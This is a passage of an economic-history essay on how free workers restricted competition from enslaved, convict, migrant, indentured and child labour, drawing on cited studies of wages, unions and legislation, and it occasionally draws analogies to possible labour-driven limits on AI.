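Northern voters had more success keeping slavery out of places it had not yet reached. In August 1846, during the war with Mexico, David Wilmot, a Democratic congressman from Pennsylvania, proposed to ban slavery from any land the United States acquired in the war. The House of Representatives passed the Wilmot Proviso, but the Senate did not. Wilmot told the House that he felt no "morbid sympathy for the slave" and wanted to preserve the new land for free white labor.

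The Free Soil Party took up the cause and won about a tenth of the popular vote in the 1848 presidential election. It brought together committed abolitionists and Democrats like Wilmot. In the 1850s, the Republican Party adopted the same demand and won over many Free Soil voters.

*Free Soil, Free Labor, Free Men* (1970), by Eric Foner, is the standard account of what these voters believed. In what Foner calls the free labor ideology, working for wages was a stage on the way to owning a farm or a shop. Slavery threatened this path because it degraded manual work and would let planters take the best western land. Few northern workers had ever competed with a slave for a job, so slavery mostly threatened their future interests, which farmers and small employers shared. Foner resists reducing the ideology to economic interest or racism. Many Republicans wanted the West for white people, but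 the party also came to defend some basic rights for Black Americans, and some of its members hated slavery on principle.

Oregon's referendum of November 1857 helps separate these motives unusually well, because voters answered two questions on the same day. They rejected slavery by 7,727 votes to 2,645 and approved a ban on free Black people moving to the state by 8,640 to 1,081. The ban stayed in Oregon's constitution until 1926. Concern for enslaved people could explain only the first result, while a wish to avoid Black competitors or neighbors explains both. Because the vote had real consequences, it is better evidence than a speech, although it can't distinguish fear for wages from simple prejudice.

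A limit driven by self-interest can still achieve far more than its backers intend. Abraham Lincoln won the presidency in 1860 on a promise to stop slavery's spread, not to abolish it where it existed. Seven slave states seceded before he took office, and the war that followed ended slavery throughout the country. Wilmot's voters helped start that process, but emancipation also required the Union army and the hundreds of thousands of enslaved people who fled to it.

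### Britain, where hardly any jobs were at stake

The best evidence against the self-interest theory comes from Britain. Hardly any British workers competed with the enslaved people who grew sugar in the Caribbean. Yet British towns sent Parliament about 12,000 petitions against the slave trade and slavery between 1788 and 1833, according to *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (Figueroa and Fouka, 2023). The paper cites an estimate that a fifth of men over 15 signed one in 1833. Some signers expected to be worse off if their petition succeeded. In Sheffield, 769 cutlers wrote in 1789 that they wanted the slave trade ended even though they would probably lose exports to Africa.

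Historians disagree about whether Britain as a whole gained from abolition. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that the sugar colonies were in decline and that abolition suited an industrial economy moving toward free trade. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the colonies were thriving and that Britain had wrecked a valuable business. The trade figures support Drescher. British ships carried 52% of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, British colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar in 1805–1806, and both shares were rising. By 1999, Kaufmann and Pape were calling Williams's claim of decline discredited in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*. Yet Walvin, in *Why Did Britain Abolish the Slave Trade?*, describes the economic explanation as this century's general consensus, though he thinks it overlooks deep changes in British culture.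 Even if Williams were right, the interest he identified was that of industrial capital, not of workers protecting their jobs.

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that Britain's campaign against the slave trade cost an average of 1.78% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867, and that about 5,000 Britons died in it, mostly from disease. Direct spending on the navy, diplomats and courts was only 0.05% a year, and compensation to slaveholders was 0.09%. The largest costs came from business that Britain gave up, including 0.55% for the slave trade and 0.54% for exports to the West Indies. These figures depend on a guess about how much Britain would otherwise have earned. (The items in their table add up to 1.95%, so the total apparently leaves something out.) Even if the true figure were much lower, the campaign would still have been a bad investment. Some of the costs were also easy to see at the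 time. The government expected to need a 4% tax rise for ten years to pay the slaveholders their £20 million, and until 1846 consumers paid at least £5 million a year extra for sugar from free labor.

Parliament could have stopped the naval patrols at any time, and some members tried to. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) summarizes research by Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, who found that ideology was the main influence on how members voted on ending the patrols. At their peak, around 1850, they occupied more than 14% of the Royal Navy's fleet. This limit outlasted several wars and many governments, even though its supporters had almost nothing to gain from it. Kaufmann and Pape suspect that inertia and national prestige helped sustain it by the 1840s.

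The campaign was also partly self-interested. Kaufmann and Pape trace its core support to Protestants outside the established church, who saw slavery as one of several evils for which God would punish England. The three largest of these denominations made up only about 3.5% of adults in 1807 and 6% by the mid-1830s, so they needed allies with other motives. In 1807 Tory leaders wanted to improve their reputation, and in 1832 the Whigs needed votes. Revolts by enslaved people also put pressure on Parliament, as Gelien Matthews discusses in History Today's *Why Did Britain Abolish the Slave Trade?* (2026).

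Material interest influenced who supported abolition. Figueroa and Fouka found that members of Parliament with industrial interests were more likely than others to vote against slavery in 1833. Abolition cost manufacturers little, since only one in Parliament had links to plantations, compared with 30% of members with merchant interests. But only 7% of titled members had such links, and they were no more likely than other members to support abolition. Values seem to explain the difference, because manufacturers spoke more about fairness and preventing harm in debates on all subjects, while aristocrats spoke about them less. Figueroa and Fouka found no sign that manufacturers expected to profit from abolition, but having little to lose left them free to act on their values.

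### What self-interest could win

White workers' self-interest was strong enough to restrict slavery where few people owned slaves, as in Oregon and perhaps Massachusetts. In Charleston, where slave owners had money and seats in the legislature, white workers couldn't even get an existing law enforced. That fits Olson's theory, since the owners were a small group too.

The motive also influenced the kind of limit people sought. Workers who feared competition asked for rules about who could enter a trade or a territory, and most were content for slavery to continue elsewhere. The British campaigners, whose own jobs were not threatened, campaigned against the slave trade everywhere and then against slavery throughout most of the empire. They also accepted a settlement that few threatened workers would have paid for, in which the slaveholders received £20 million and the people they had enslaved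 received nothing.

These are a few famous cases, and free workers may have behaved differently in others. But if limits on AI come mainly from incumbent workers, this history suggests that most supporters of those limits will accept the same AI systems in other people's occupations.

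## Convict labor: union campaigns, federal bans and measured effects

After the Civil War, free workers faced new competition from cheap prison labor. The Thirteenth Amendment had ended slavery except as a punishment for crime, and many states put their prisoners to work making barrels, shoes and clothes for sale. Free workers had stronger organizations and weaker opponents than the Southern craftsmen who had petitioned against slave labor, and by the late 1930s they had won most of what they asked for. Economists have since tried to measure how much the competition hurt free workers and how much it led them to organize.

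### How states sold prisoners' work

The argument over convict labor was largely about who should run the work and who could buy the products. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Convict Labor in 1923* (1925) distinguishes these systems:

- *Lease:* a private business took the convicts away, fed, housed and guarded them, and paid the state for their labor.
- *Contract:* the convicts stayed in prison, where a contractor supplied the raw material, supervised the work and paid the state a fixed amount per prisoner.
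- *Piece-price:* the contractor paid for each finished article, while prison officials set the day's quota and usually supervised.
- *State account:* the state ran the factory itself, sold the goods on the open market and took the profit or loss.
- *State use:* the state ran the factory but supplied only its own institutions.

Prisoners also built roads and public buildings, which the bureau counts separately.

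Before the Civil War, most prisons lost money on this work because wardens had to teach a whole craft to men who would soon leave. Factory machinery let them teach a single task instead. In 1870 about 3,500 American prisoners worked under such systems, all of them in New York. By 1886 the number was 45,277, or 70% of all prisoners, according to *Economic Consequences of the U.S. Convict Labor System* (Poyker, 2019). Under leasing, the most notorious system, Southern employers bid for overwhelmingly Black prisoners and worked them in brutal conditions, as the Economic Policy Institute describes. But leasing covered only a fifth of working convicts in 1886, and most of the others worked inside Northern prisons.

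Poyker estimates that a convict cost about 19% as much as a free worker that year. He divided the weekly cost of keeping a working prisoner by a free worker's weekly wage in the same industry and state. The ratio ranged from 8.5% in stone, clay and glass to 41% in primary metals. It doesn't account for how much each worker produced, so the gap in the cost of a finished barrel may have been smaller.

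### Could so few convicts hurt free workers?

Many officials thought the unions were exaggerating the problem. The federal labor commissioner's 1886 survey found only one convict at work for every 300 free workers in the mechanical trades. According to *Labor Unionism and Convict Labor* (Hiller, 1915), an early history of the dispute, prominent prison officials then accused the unions of greed and prejudice. Poyker's figure is higher, at up to 2% of manufacturing workers, but still small.

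But convict labor hurt some trades more than national averages suggest. In 1882 the state prison at Joliet, Illinois, began to make the simple barrels that Chicago's meatpackers used. Between 1885 and 1895 the average yearly pay of the free coopers who made such barrels fell from $613 to $432, a drop of 30%. Pay fell only 8.6% for coopers who made beer barrels, which required more skill and which the prison didn't produce.

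The coopers' case is persuasive, but comparing many towns with and without prisons could easily mislead. States might have put prisons in places that were already poor, and some wardens seem to have chosen trades in which unions kept wages high. Poyker addresses these problems with a natural experiment. States built their older prisons before 1870 to hold people, with little thought of running factories. When new laws introduced convict labor, counties near large old prisons faced more competition from it, for reasons that had little to do with their wages at the time. A county counts as heavily exposed to this competition if prisons could ship goods there cheaply and many of its workers made the same goods. Poyker uses only the part of each county's exposure that the old prisons predict (economists call the old prisons an "instrument").

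He finds that between 1880 and 1900, manufacturing wages grew by 9.6 percentage points less in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th, a difference of about half a point a year. Labor-force participation also did worse in the more exposed county, by 2.4 percentage points over the same period.

The key assumption is that the old prisons affected later wages only through convict labor. States had tended to build prisons near large towns, railroads and navigable rivers, which could affect wages in other ways. Poyker controls for population, urbanization and access to markets, and shows that counties near old prisons had no unusual wage growth in the 1860s. These checks support the assumption, but they can't rule out another change that affected the same places after 1880.

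Poyker also estimates that manufacturing wages nationwide, which were growing by about 2% a year, would have grown by about 2.5% without convict labor. This national estimate is much less certain than the comparison between counties. If prison goods drove business from Chicago to a town farther away, the gap between the two places would overstate the national loss. Half a percentage point a year is also a lot to attribute to so few convicts.

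### Women and machines

Women seem to have lost the most. Prisons made large amounts of clothing and shoes, and few other industries hired women in large numbers. Poyker writes that the effect on women's wages was 3.8 times the effect on men's, but the coefficients in his table imply a ratio closer to 1.6. He also lacked the data to use the old prisons properly here, so this result is a correlation for the 1890s and weaker evidence than his main result.

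His explanation is political. Male unions fought hard to keep prisons out of their trades, and women had much less power to do the same, so over time prisons moved into women's work. Clothes and shoes made up about 45% of the value of prison goods in 1886 and 75% by 1932. If this is right, some of the unions' early victories simply moved the competition onto people who couldn't resist it. One garment manufacturer told federal investigators in the 1920s that it had closed a plant employing 50 girls, because prisons had taken over the cheap dresses on which beginners used to learn. (Manufacturers had every reason to complain, but the closure is at least a specific claim.)

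Employers responded with new technology. Comparing the same two levels of exposure, Poyker finds that the more exposed county had 84 more patents per decade in industries that competed with prisons. The average county had about 85. He finds no such effect in other industries, which makes it more likely that prison competition was the cause. Firms in exposed places also used more capital per worker, partly because they bought labor-saving machinery and partly because firms that relied on labor closed. Some free workers may therefore have lost work first to convicts and then to machines their employers bought to compete with convicts.

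### Competition and the growth of unions

*Convicts and Comrades* (Sezer 2024) similarly uses old prisons to study whether convict labor made free workers organize. It covers 15 Southern and border states between 1886 and 1905, where most convicts were Black and most industrial workers were white. It measures organization by counting local assemblies of the Knights of Labor, a federation that included up to a fifth of American workers at its peak in 1886.

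In her model, workers pay to form a union when the wages they expect to recover by ending convict labor outweigh the cost of organizing and the risk of a failed strike. More convict labor means lower wages for free workers, so they have more to gain by organizing. Consistent with this, she estimates that a 10% rise in a county's convict labor relative to its population led to 9.5% more assemblies and 16% more strikes.

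These percentages look large because unions were rare. The average county had 1.23 assemblies and 0.28 strikes, so the effect is one extra assembly for every eight or nine counties and one extra strike for every 22.

Sezer has to assume that the old prisons affected unions only through convict labor. That would be wrong if railroads and dense populations attracted prisons and also made unions easier to organize. She controls for both, and finds no link between the old prisons and the growth of unions before convict labor began. Her estimate for assemblies falls by about half when she adds economic controls, including population density, so these factors explain part of the raw pattern, but the estimate remains statistically significant.

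Poyker's evidence on strikes appears to point the other way. In a survey of firms from the 1880s, those that competed with prison goods were 15 percentage points less likely to have a strike, and their workers were more likely to lose when they did strike. He suspects that employers used convicts as strikebreakers. But the strike finding is only a correlation, and his survey isn't representative. Sezer's explanation is that the places with the most convict labor were also the best at repressing unions, which would hide any tendency of convict labor to provoke union organizing. Convict labor could have both weakened strikes and provoked organizing, since workers have a reason to organize against a practice that breaks their strikes.

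Sezer also finds that where convict labor increased, wage growth slowed in places without a union but did not slow significantly in places with active unions. The unions may have protected their members' pay, although places that could sustain a union probably differed in other ways too. She even finds more union members in 2020 in counties that once relied heavily on convict labor. That result depends on county figures that the publisher of a consumer survey estimates with a model, and many other things affected union membership over the more than a century in between.

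### What the unions asked for

Free workers objected to convict labor long before the Knights existed. In 1823 New York mechanics said they would vote only for candidates who promised to stop prisoners from displacing them. Two years later, mainly because of such complaints, the state moved a prison out of New York City and set the inmates to work in a quarry at what is now Sing Sing.

Many of the early victories protected a single trade. Hatters in New Jersey won a ban on making hats in the Trenton prison in 1878, and New York followed in 1883. California limited its prisoners' commercial work to jute sacks, which hardly anyone else in the state made except a few Chinese workers, who could not vote. These laws resemble the requests of the white mechanics who wanted slaves moved from the workshops back to the fields, because they kept prisoners out of a particular occupation but let them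 compete with workers in others.

At their 1886 assembly in Richmond, the Knights of Labor made broader demands. They called on states to abolish the lease, contract and piece-price systems, to brand prison goods and stop their shipment, and to limit prisoners' access to powerful machinery. The limit on machinery is hard to explain except as a way to make convicts less productive.

Hiller nevertheless warns against reducing the campaign to self-interest. He considers fear of competition the chief motive but says nobody can fully separate it from the others. The moral arguments also changed over time. Early craftsmen were insulted to share a trade with felons and did not want former prisoners in their workshops. By 1901 the American Federation of Labor was calling the contract system a wrong to the convicts themselves, and unions wanted prisoners to receive education, humane treatment and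 payments for their families. No national union body asked for prisoners to sit idle. Prison reformers also supported the move to public control, so the campaign had moral as well as self-interested backers.

Tennessee miners used force against convict leasing before the legislature acted. The Tennessee Coal and Iron Company leased convicts from the state and used them as "an effective club to hold over the head of free labor". In July 1891, 300 striking miners seized 40 prisoners and their guards, marched them five miles to a railroad and shipped them to Knoxville in boxcars. More attacks followed. In 1893 the legislature voted to end leasing when the company's contract expired in 1896, as OnLabor, a labor law site, recounts. The miners had ended the company's use of convicts, but the state then opened its own coal mine at Brushy Mountain and worked convicts there.

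By 1911, 26 states had completely ended the contract system. Hiller says the restrictions came earliest where competition was strongest and where sympathy, "and the labor vote", were greatest. At first many states switched to state account, which did nothing for free workers because the goods still reached the market at low prices. Unions gradually settled on state use as the best available remedy, although some of their members complained that it gave convicts public work that should have gone to free citizens.

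### Congress and the courts

A state could stop its own prisons from selling goods on the open market, but its shops could still sell shirts made in another state's prisons. New York tried to require labels on out-of-state prison goods and make dealers buy a license, but several of its judges held such laws unconstitutional. Only Congress clearly had the power to regulate trade between states.

Congress considered a ban in 1888. *House Report on Convict Labor (1888)* (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013) reprints parts of the debate. Manufacturers, unions and reform groups supported the bill. Prison officials, contractors and some state governments opposed it, and the leading opponent in the House represented the district that contained Joliet prison. The committee's majority said the bill's promoters did not want to interfere with how any state employed its convicts, only to protect citizens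 of other states from the results. John O'Neill, the committee's chairman, admitted under questioning that the same principle would let Congress ban goods made by other "cheap labor", such as Chinese workers in California. The House never held a final vote.

A law came four decades later, when the Hawes-Cooper Act of January 1929 let states apply their own laws to prison goods from other states as soon as the goods arrived. It took effect in 1934, to give prisons time to adjust. Ennis's *Hawes-Cooper Act* attributes the law to cooperation between organized labor and business, which both objected to the low prices of prison goods. On Olson's theory of small groups with large stakes, this was a strong alliance. It faced prison officials, who had institutions to run, and taxpayers and shoppers, who each had little to lose.

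The Ashurst-Sumners Act of July 1935 went further by making it a federal crime to knowingly ship prison goods into a state for sale or use in violation of that state's law. It also required a label on every package of prison goods that crossed a state line. By then 21 states, with more than 75 million people in total, had banned open-market sales of prison goods.

The U.S. Supreme Court upheld both laws. In *Whitfield v. Ohio* (1936), it upheld the Hawes-Cooper Act and Ohio's ban on selling prison goods. The next year, it ruled unanimously against a Kentucky company that used convicts to make horse collars and harness. A railroad had refused 25 of the company's shipments because they lacked the new labels, and the company argued that Congress couldn't ban useful and harmless articles from interstate trade. The Court held that Congress could help states keep out prison goods, just as it had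 helped dry states keep out liquor. In the Court's view, the harm to free workers justified the law, because they could not compete with people forced to work for little or nothing.

By the end of 1937, only ten states still allowed unrestricted sales of prison-made goods, according to *Cushman*, a University of Virginia School of Law report on a lecture by the legal scholar Barry Cushman. In 1940 Congress extended the shipping ban to goods bound for any state, regardless of that state's law, with exceptions for farm products and goods for government use.

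Free workers' wages may have recovered as a result. Poyker compares counties using a measure of how much competition from prison labor fell. Between 1940 and 1950, women's wages grew 6.2 percentage points more in a county at the 75th percentile of this measure than in one at the 25th, and men's grew 3.1 points more. But the Second World War transformed manufacturing in those years, and he finds no matching rise in manufacturing's share of employment.

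### What the bans did for prisoners

The federal laws restricted the sale of prison goods but left forced work for the state lawful, a distinction that also matters for AI welfare. Ashurst-Sumners exempted goods that federal prisoners made for the federal government, and states could still use their own prisoners' products. A prisoner who had been forced to sew shirts for a contractor could now be forced to sew them for a state hospital, often still without pay. But ending the lease and contract systems removed private businesses that had profited from driving prisoners hard, which may have been a real improvement for those prisoners.

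The other likely result was idleness, which most prison officials had predicted when they opposed the Hawes-Cooper Act. In 1923, when 62% of prison goods by value still went to the open market, 61% of prisoners did productive work and 6% were idle. By 1932, after many states had acted on their own but before the federal law took effect, the share doing productive work had fallen to 52%. Ennis reports that enforcement then caused a financial crisis in a number of prisons, which lost income and had to pay to supervise idle prisoners. In 1935 President Franklin Roosevelt created the Prison Industries Reorganization Administration to help states find meaningful work for these prisoners.

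It is uncertain how many more prisoners became idle, but the 1923 survey shows that state use could leave many without work. New Jersey already employed nearly all its working prisoners that way, and 36% of its prisoners were idle. New York and Ohio also kept their prisoners' work off the open market and had few officially idle, but they assigned half or more of their prisoners to domestic chores such as cooking and cleaning, compared with 30% nationally. Some of the prisoners assigned to chores may have had little to do. State use made prisoners' work depend on what the government needed, although a government can buy enough furniture and clothing to keep prisoners employed.

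The system survives today. According to OnLabor, medically fit federal prisoners must work or risk punishments that include solitary confinement. Federal Prison Industries, a government corporation, may sell only to the federal government, and it paid prisoners between $0.23 and $1.15 an hour when OnLabor described it in the mid-2010s. Murphy (2026) wants legislators to repeal the rules that direct public agencies to buy from prisons, along with the statutes that authorize prison industries. She argues that these laws tie incarceration to profit and help sustain exploitative labor. People concerned mainly with prisoners thus oppose the remedy that unions accepted to protect free workers.

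### Readmission at the market wage

Congress slightly reopened the market in 1979 with the Prison Industry Enhancement Certification Program, which lets approved prisons work with private companies and ship the products across state lines. Its conditions protect free workers. Pay must be at least the local rate for similar work, and prisons must consult local unions before a project begins. The project must not displace existing workers or use trades with a surplus of local labor. Prisoners must volunteer, and the prison can deduct up to 80% of their wages for taxes, room and board, family support and victims' programs.

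In Bonacich's terms, this replaced exclusion with equalization. The program has stayed very small. It employed 5,496 prisoners at the end of 2022, according to the National Correctional Industries Association's *Certification & Cost Accounting Center Listing*. That was less than half a percent of state and federal prisoners. In 1923 the contract and piece-price systems had employed 9,660, or 11% of a much smaller prison population. One plausible reason for the program's size is that most companies wanted convicts only because they were cheap. Security rules, paperwork and the difficulty of running a business inside a prison must also put companies off, so we can't tell from these numbers how much the wage rule matters by itself.

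The ban has nevertheless outlasted the Knights of Labor by generations, as well as most of the shoe and garment factory jobs it protected. This is some evidence against the idea that labor-driven limits last only as long as the workers who wanted them, although unions still had enough influence in 1979 to get a role for themselves written into the exception.

Before deductions, prisoners in the program earn far more than those who work for the government. Gross wages came to $10.4 million in the first quarter of 2026, a quarter of it in Kansas, according to the National Correctional Industries Association's *Prison Industry Enhancement Certification Program Quarterly Report*. Deductions took $6.2 million, more than half of it for room and board. In Iowa, 400 prisoners worked 602,423 hours in 2025 for $7.4 million, or $12.31 an hour, according to Iowa Prison Industries' *PIECP*. At Iowa's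 deduction rate in early 2026, a prisoner would keep about $2.40 an hour.

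## Migrant, indentured and child workers: who gained from the restrictions

American unions that fought prison labor often fought the employment of migrants and children too. Some of the limits such campaigns produced, in the United States and elsewhere, lasted for generations, and economists have measured how several affected jobs and wages. The workers who wanted a limit did not always gain from it. The people it restricted sometimes lost their homes, although children who went to school instead of working in a mill probably benefited.

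### Chinese Exclusion and the language of slavery

In 1880 about 12% of working-age men in the western United States were Chinese. Many had come to mine gold or build the transcontinental railroad and had since moved into other trades. *The Impact of the Chinese Exclusion Act* (Long, Medici and colleagues, 2024) reports that they made at least half of California's boots and shoes in the 1870s, when there were four applicants for every job. White workers organized against them, and Denis Kearney, the Irish-born leader of the Workingmen's Party of California, made "The Chinese must go" a slogan.

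Many opponents of Chinese immigration said they were fighting slavery. They called the migrants "coolies", a term for Asian laborers bound by indenture, often through fraud or force. There was a brutal coolie trade, mainly to Cuba and Peru, and in 1862 Congress banned American ships from taking part in it, with an exception for Chinese people who were traveling by choice. A California law of the same year, titled as a measure to protect "free white labor" against Chinese coolies, imposed a monthly tax on most Chinese workers, whether or not they were indentured. The tax therefore fell on the people who were supposedly enslaved. In 1879 the state's new constitution called "Asiatic coolieism" a form of slavery and banned corporations from employing any Chinese person.

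Most Chinese workers in California were not coolies in this sense. They had usually borrowed the fare and could leave an employer. Contractors, many of them Chinese merchants, often hired them out in gangs, which a suspicious observer could have mistaken for bondage. But exclusion freed nobody from a contract, and it kept Chinese laborers out whether or not anyone had coerced them. Hardly any politician wanted to defend slavery after the Civil War, so the antislavery argument helped people who wanted fewer competitors, or fewer Chinese neighbors, appeal to voters who cared about neither.

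The Chinese Exclusion Act of 1882 barred Chinese laborers from entering the country for ten years and barred all Chinese immigrants from becoming citizens. The House of Representatives passed it by 202 votes to 37, with the support of every western member. The main opponents were business owners, who thought Chinese workers would be hard to replace. Most House members came from eastern districts where hardly any Chinese people lived, so competition for jobs can't explain the whole vote. Racism explains some of it. One early supporter of exclusion, Senator John F. Miller of California, told his colleagues that the Chinese were "a degraded and inferior race".

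Congress renewed the ban in 1892, made it indefinite in 1902 and repealed it only in 1943, when China was an ally in the Second World War. By then most of the workers who had campaigned for it must have been dead. Chinese immigrants couldn't become citizens and so couldn't vote against the ban, which probably helped it last. After repeal, only 105 Chinese immigrants a year could enter until Congress changed the law in 1965.

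### Did white workers gain from exclusion?

Long and colleagues compared counties in eight western states between 1850 and 1940. In half of these counties, more than 4% of the population was Chinese in 1880, so exclusion should have affected those counties more. The comparison accounts for differences in railroads and mining, which had attracted the first Chinese migrants.

After 1882, the heavily affected counties had a Chinese male workforce 64% smaller, a white male workforce about 28% smaller and manufacturing output 62% smaller than they would otherwise have had. The whole region was booming, so these gaps reflect slower growth rather than decline. The average county's white population rose from 4,126 in 1880 to 39,141 in 1940.

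Counties with many Chinese residents might have done worse later because of something else they had in common. To check, Long and colleagues looked for eastern counties with the same characteristics, where Chinese migrants might have settled if they had landed on the Atlantic coast. Those counties grew faster than others after 1882, which suggests that the characteristics did no harm. Neighboring counties in the West didn't gain, so the losses don't seem to come from businesses moving to the next county. But the estimates include the effects of everything that happened to Asian migrants after 1882, including later federal bans and mob violence, so the Act alone may have done less damage.

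There were fewer white workers in these counties mainly because fewer men came from the eastern states and abroad. The Act had little or no effect on how many western-born white men worked there, except in mining, where their numbers rose. The evidence therefore doesn't show that white workers campaigned against their own interests. A worker who already had a job in California might have welcomed a law that kept out Chinese rivals and also discouraged newcomers from Ohio.

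The census didn't record wages before 1940, so Long and colleagues estimated income from occupation. By that measure, white workers did about 4% worse, which could mean that exclusion hurt individual workers or that fewer skilled people moved west. Long and colleagues also report that another economist, Hoi, tracked individual American-born men between censuses and found that low-skilled workers' wages rose after the Chinese left. Birthplace is a poor guide to who was already working in the West, since most white men working there in 1882 were born elsewhere. On balance, exclusion seems to have made the region poorer but helped at least some of the workers who demanded it.

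### Deporting the Pacific Islanders

From the 1860s, sugar planters in Queensland, then a British colony and now an Australian state, used indentured workers from Pacific islands such as the Solomons and the New Hebrides (now Vanuatu). Most signed on for three years. Recruiters kidnapped some and misled others, according to the National Museum of Australia's *Islander labourers*. It quotes the activist Faith Bandler, who called the system a form of slavery and said her father had not signed a contract or been paid.

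Queensland first tried what Bonacich would call a caste system. According to a handout from Ipswich City Council, laws of 1880 and 1884 confined Islanders to the sugar districts and then to menial field work such as planting and weeding, and kept them out of sugar mills and domestic service. Exclusion came after the colonies united as Australia in 1901. The new Labor Party, which trade unions had founded, wanted a white workforce, and neither of the larger parties could govern comfortably without its votes. One of the federal parliament's first acts, the Pacific Island Labourers Act, ended recruitment in March 1904 and provided for the deportation of most Islanders after 1906. About 10,000 Islanders were living in Australia when it passed, and only some 700 were exempt.

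The government's aim was openly racial, but it also made a humanitarian argument. In 1902 Alfred Deakin, then acting prime minister, defended the Act as part of creating a white Australia. He also cited kidnapping, deception, the high death rate among the workers and the depopulation of their islands (Clive Moore, *Good-bye, Queensland, good-bye, White Australia; Good-bye Christians*, 2000). These abuses were a good reason to stop recruiting, but not to deport a market gardener who had lived in Queensland for twenty years.

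Cheap labor is also an incomplete explanation. Moore writes that by 1901 Islanders cost employers about as much as Europeans did, partly because many had stayed on after their first contracts and learned to bargain. If the conflict had been only about the price of labor, it should have been fading. A ban on recruitment would have dealt with any fear unions might still have had of new, inexperienced recruits.

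White workers did get the jobs. White people made up 78% of the sugar industry's farmers and workers by 1905 and 94% by 1911, although Queensland's director of sugar research had warned that deportation would paralyze the industry and that white workers would take ten years to fill the gap. But the government also paid growers and millers who used only white labor between £1 and £2 per ton of sugar, and £3 from 1905. Most of the shift came before the deportations began, so the payments and the end of recruitment may have mattered more than the deportations. No comparison group exists to separate these effects.

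The Act ended a coercive system by deporting Islanders, many of whom had since made lives in Australia. The deportations lasted from late 1906 to mid-1908 and split up families. In February 1902 Lord Lamington, recently governor of Queensland, pointed out in the House of Lords that the Act did not oblige anyone to return Islanders to their own villages or to make sure they would be safe on landing (Hansard 1902). About 2,500 people stayed and suffered severe discrimination, according to the Parliamentary Education Office's *Pacific Islanders Labourers Act 1901*. Australia did not open a program for seasonal farm workers from the Pacific again until 2008.

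### The end of the bracero program

In 1942 the United States and Mexico agreed to let Mexican men, known as braceros, work temporarily on American farms. Unions, churches and advocates for farm workers came to oppose the program, arguing that growers mistreated braceros and used them to hold down wages and break strikes. The Kennedy administration accepted much of this argument, and the program ended in December 1964.

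The change shut out almost half a million workers, and the government meant it to improve pay and employment for Americans. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2018), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, tested whether it did by comparing farm wages and employment in states that had relied heavily on braceros with those in states that had used few or none. If braceros had held wages down, wages should have risen faster after 1964 in the states that lost the most of them.

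They found no sign of this. Farms didn't employ more domestic workers either, apart from a brief increase between 1964 and 1966 that also occurred in states that had never had braceros. Almost all the braceros went home: in 1964 Mexico recorded 179,298 leaving and 179,535 returning. Arrests at the border barely rose for several years, so the same men coming back illegally is unlikely to explain these findings.

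Growers replaced the braceros with machines where they could. Tomato harvesters that roughly doubled each worker's output had been on sale since the late 1950s, but few growers had bought one. California's tomato growers adopted them rapidly as soon as the program ended. Ohio, which grew tomatoes with hardly any braceros, had no comparable jump in adoption. Machines already harvested 78% of the cotton crop by 1964, and the loss of braceros sped up the mechanization of the rest.

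No such machine existed for asparagus, strawberries, lettuce or melons. Growers of those crops produced less, and output stayed lower for years in the states that had relied on braceros. Clemens and colleagues argue that wages didn't move because farmers who bought harvesters or planted less didn't need to offer higher wages to attract American workers.

San (2021), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, matched patents to crops and found that inventions increased sharply for the crops that lost the most labor, especially for tasks that had needed many workers. Yet changes in farm values suggest that, even with these substitutes for labor, owners lost from the policy and would rather have kept the braceros.

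Finding no wage gain does not prove there was none, and statewide averages could hide a gain in a few crops. Nine months after the program ended, grape pickers in Delano, California, began a strike that eventually won the first major union contracts for the state's farm workers. Growers could no longer replace strikers with braceros. Some American farm workers may therefore have gained bargaining power, even if most saw no difference in their pay. Any such advantage was limited because illegal migration rose sharply in the early 1970s and growers can now hire temporary foreign workers under another visa.

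### When workers want their own children banned from work

Child labor is a harder case for the theory that workers support restrictions to keep out cheaper competitors, because those competitors may include their own children. *The macroeconomics of child labor regulation* (2005), by the economists Matthias Doepke and Fabrizio Zilibotti, models this conflict. In the model, children compete mainly with unskilled adults, so a ban raises unskilled adults' wages. Unskilled workers should therefore support a ban unless their own children earn a large share of the family's income.

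Suppose an unskilled man earns $10 a week and a ban on child labor would raise his pay to $11. If his two children are at school, he gains $1. His neighbor does the same job but has three working children who bring home $2 each. The neighbor would gain $1 in pay but lose the $6 his children earn, so he sides with the employers against the ban.

Parents can't easily reverse the decision to have a large family, so the neighbor will oppose the ban for years. Two similar countries can therefore get stuck in different positions. In one, parents expect their children to work, have many of them and vote against a ban. In the other, a ban exists, so parents have fewer children, send them to school and vote to keep it. New technology that rewards skill can move a country from the first position to the second, because schooling pays better and young parents choose smaller families. Eventually enough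 workers have nothing to lose from a ban, and it passes. Doepke and Zilibotti point to Britain, where regulation came after a period of rising wage inequality. The model's logic is plausible, but the timing in one country is weak evidence for it.

In the model, a self-interested limit might last because people who have arranged their lives around a rule have a stake in keeping it, even if their parents opposed it. The same process could work against limits on AI once people have built their businesses around AI.

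Partial limits can weaken support for broader ones. In a 2010 follow-up paper, Doepke and Zilibotti argue that trade pressure from rich countries can delay a general ban on child labor. If a boycott drives children out of export factories and into work that adults don't want, unskilled adults no longer compete with them and lose their reason to support a ban. Something similar could happen with AI if truck drivers won a ban on driverless trucks and then stopped campaigning for wider limits.

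### What American child labor laws changed

Some backers of American child labor laws had no jobs at stake. Whaples, an economic historian, emphasizes the National Child Labor Committee, founded in 1904, and reformers such as Florence Kelley and Felix Adler. The reformers argued that factory work harmed children and kept them out of school. Unions, whose members stood to gain, also supported the laws. By 1900, 24 states had set a minimum age for factory work, typically about 14 in the Northeast, and 17 more did so by 1910.

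Child labor fell dramatically between 1880 and 1920, but the economist Carolyn Moehling found in 1999 that minimum age laws contributed relatively little to the long decline. Using samples from the censuses of 1880, 1900 and 1910, she in effect tested whether children just below the minimum age left work faster than slightly older ones, and whether that difference was larger in states that had adopted a limit. We would expect her result if legislators mostly banned work that families and employers were already giving up.

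Feigenbaum and Russo, in *The Effect of Child Labor Laws on Child Labor*, found instead that the laws had large effects. They used complete census records from 1880 to 1930 rather than samples. The effects were strongest in big cities, among the children of immigrants and among children whose parents worked in manufacturing or textiles. These results deserve more weight than the earlier ones, because a small sample can easily miss an effect confined to certain places. Between 1910 and 1930, minimum ages were more than twice as effective for children born after their state had begun to register births, since inspectors could then check a child's age.

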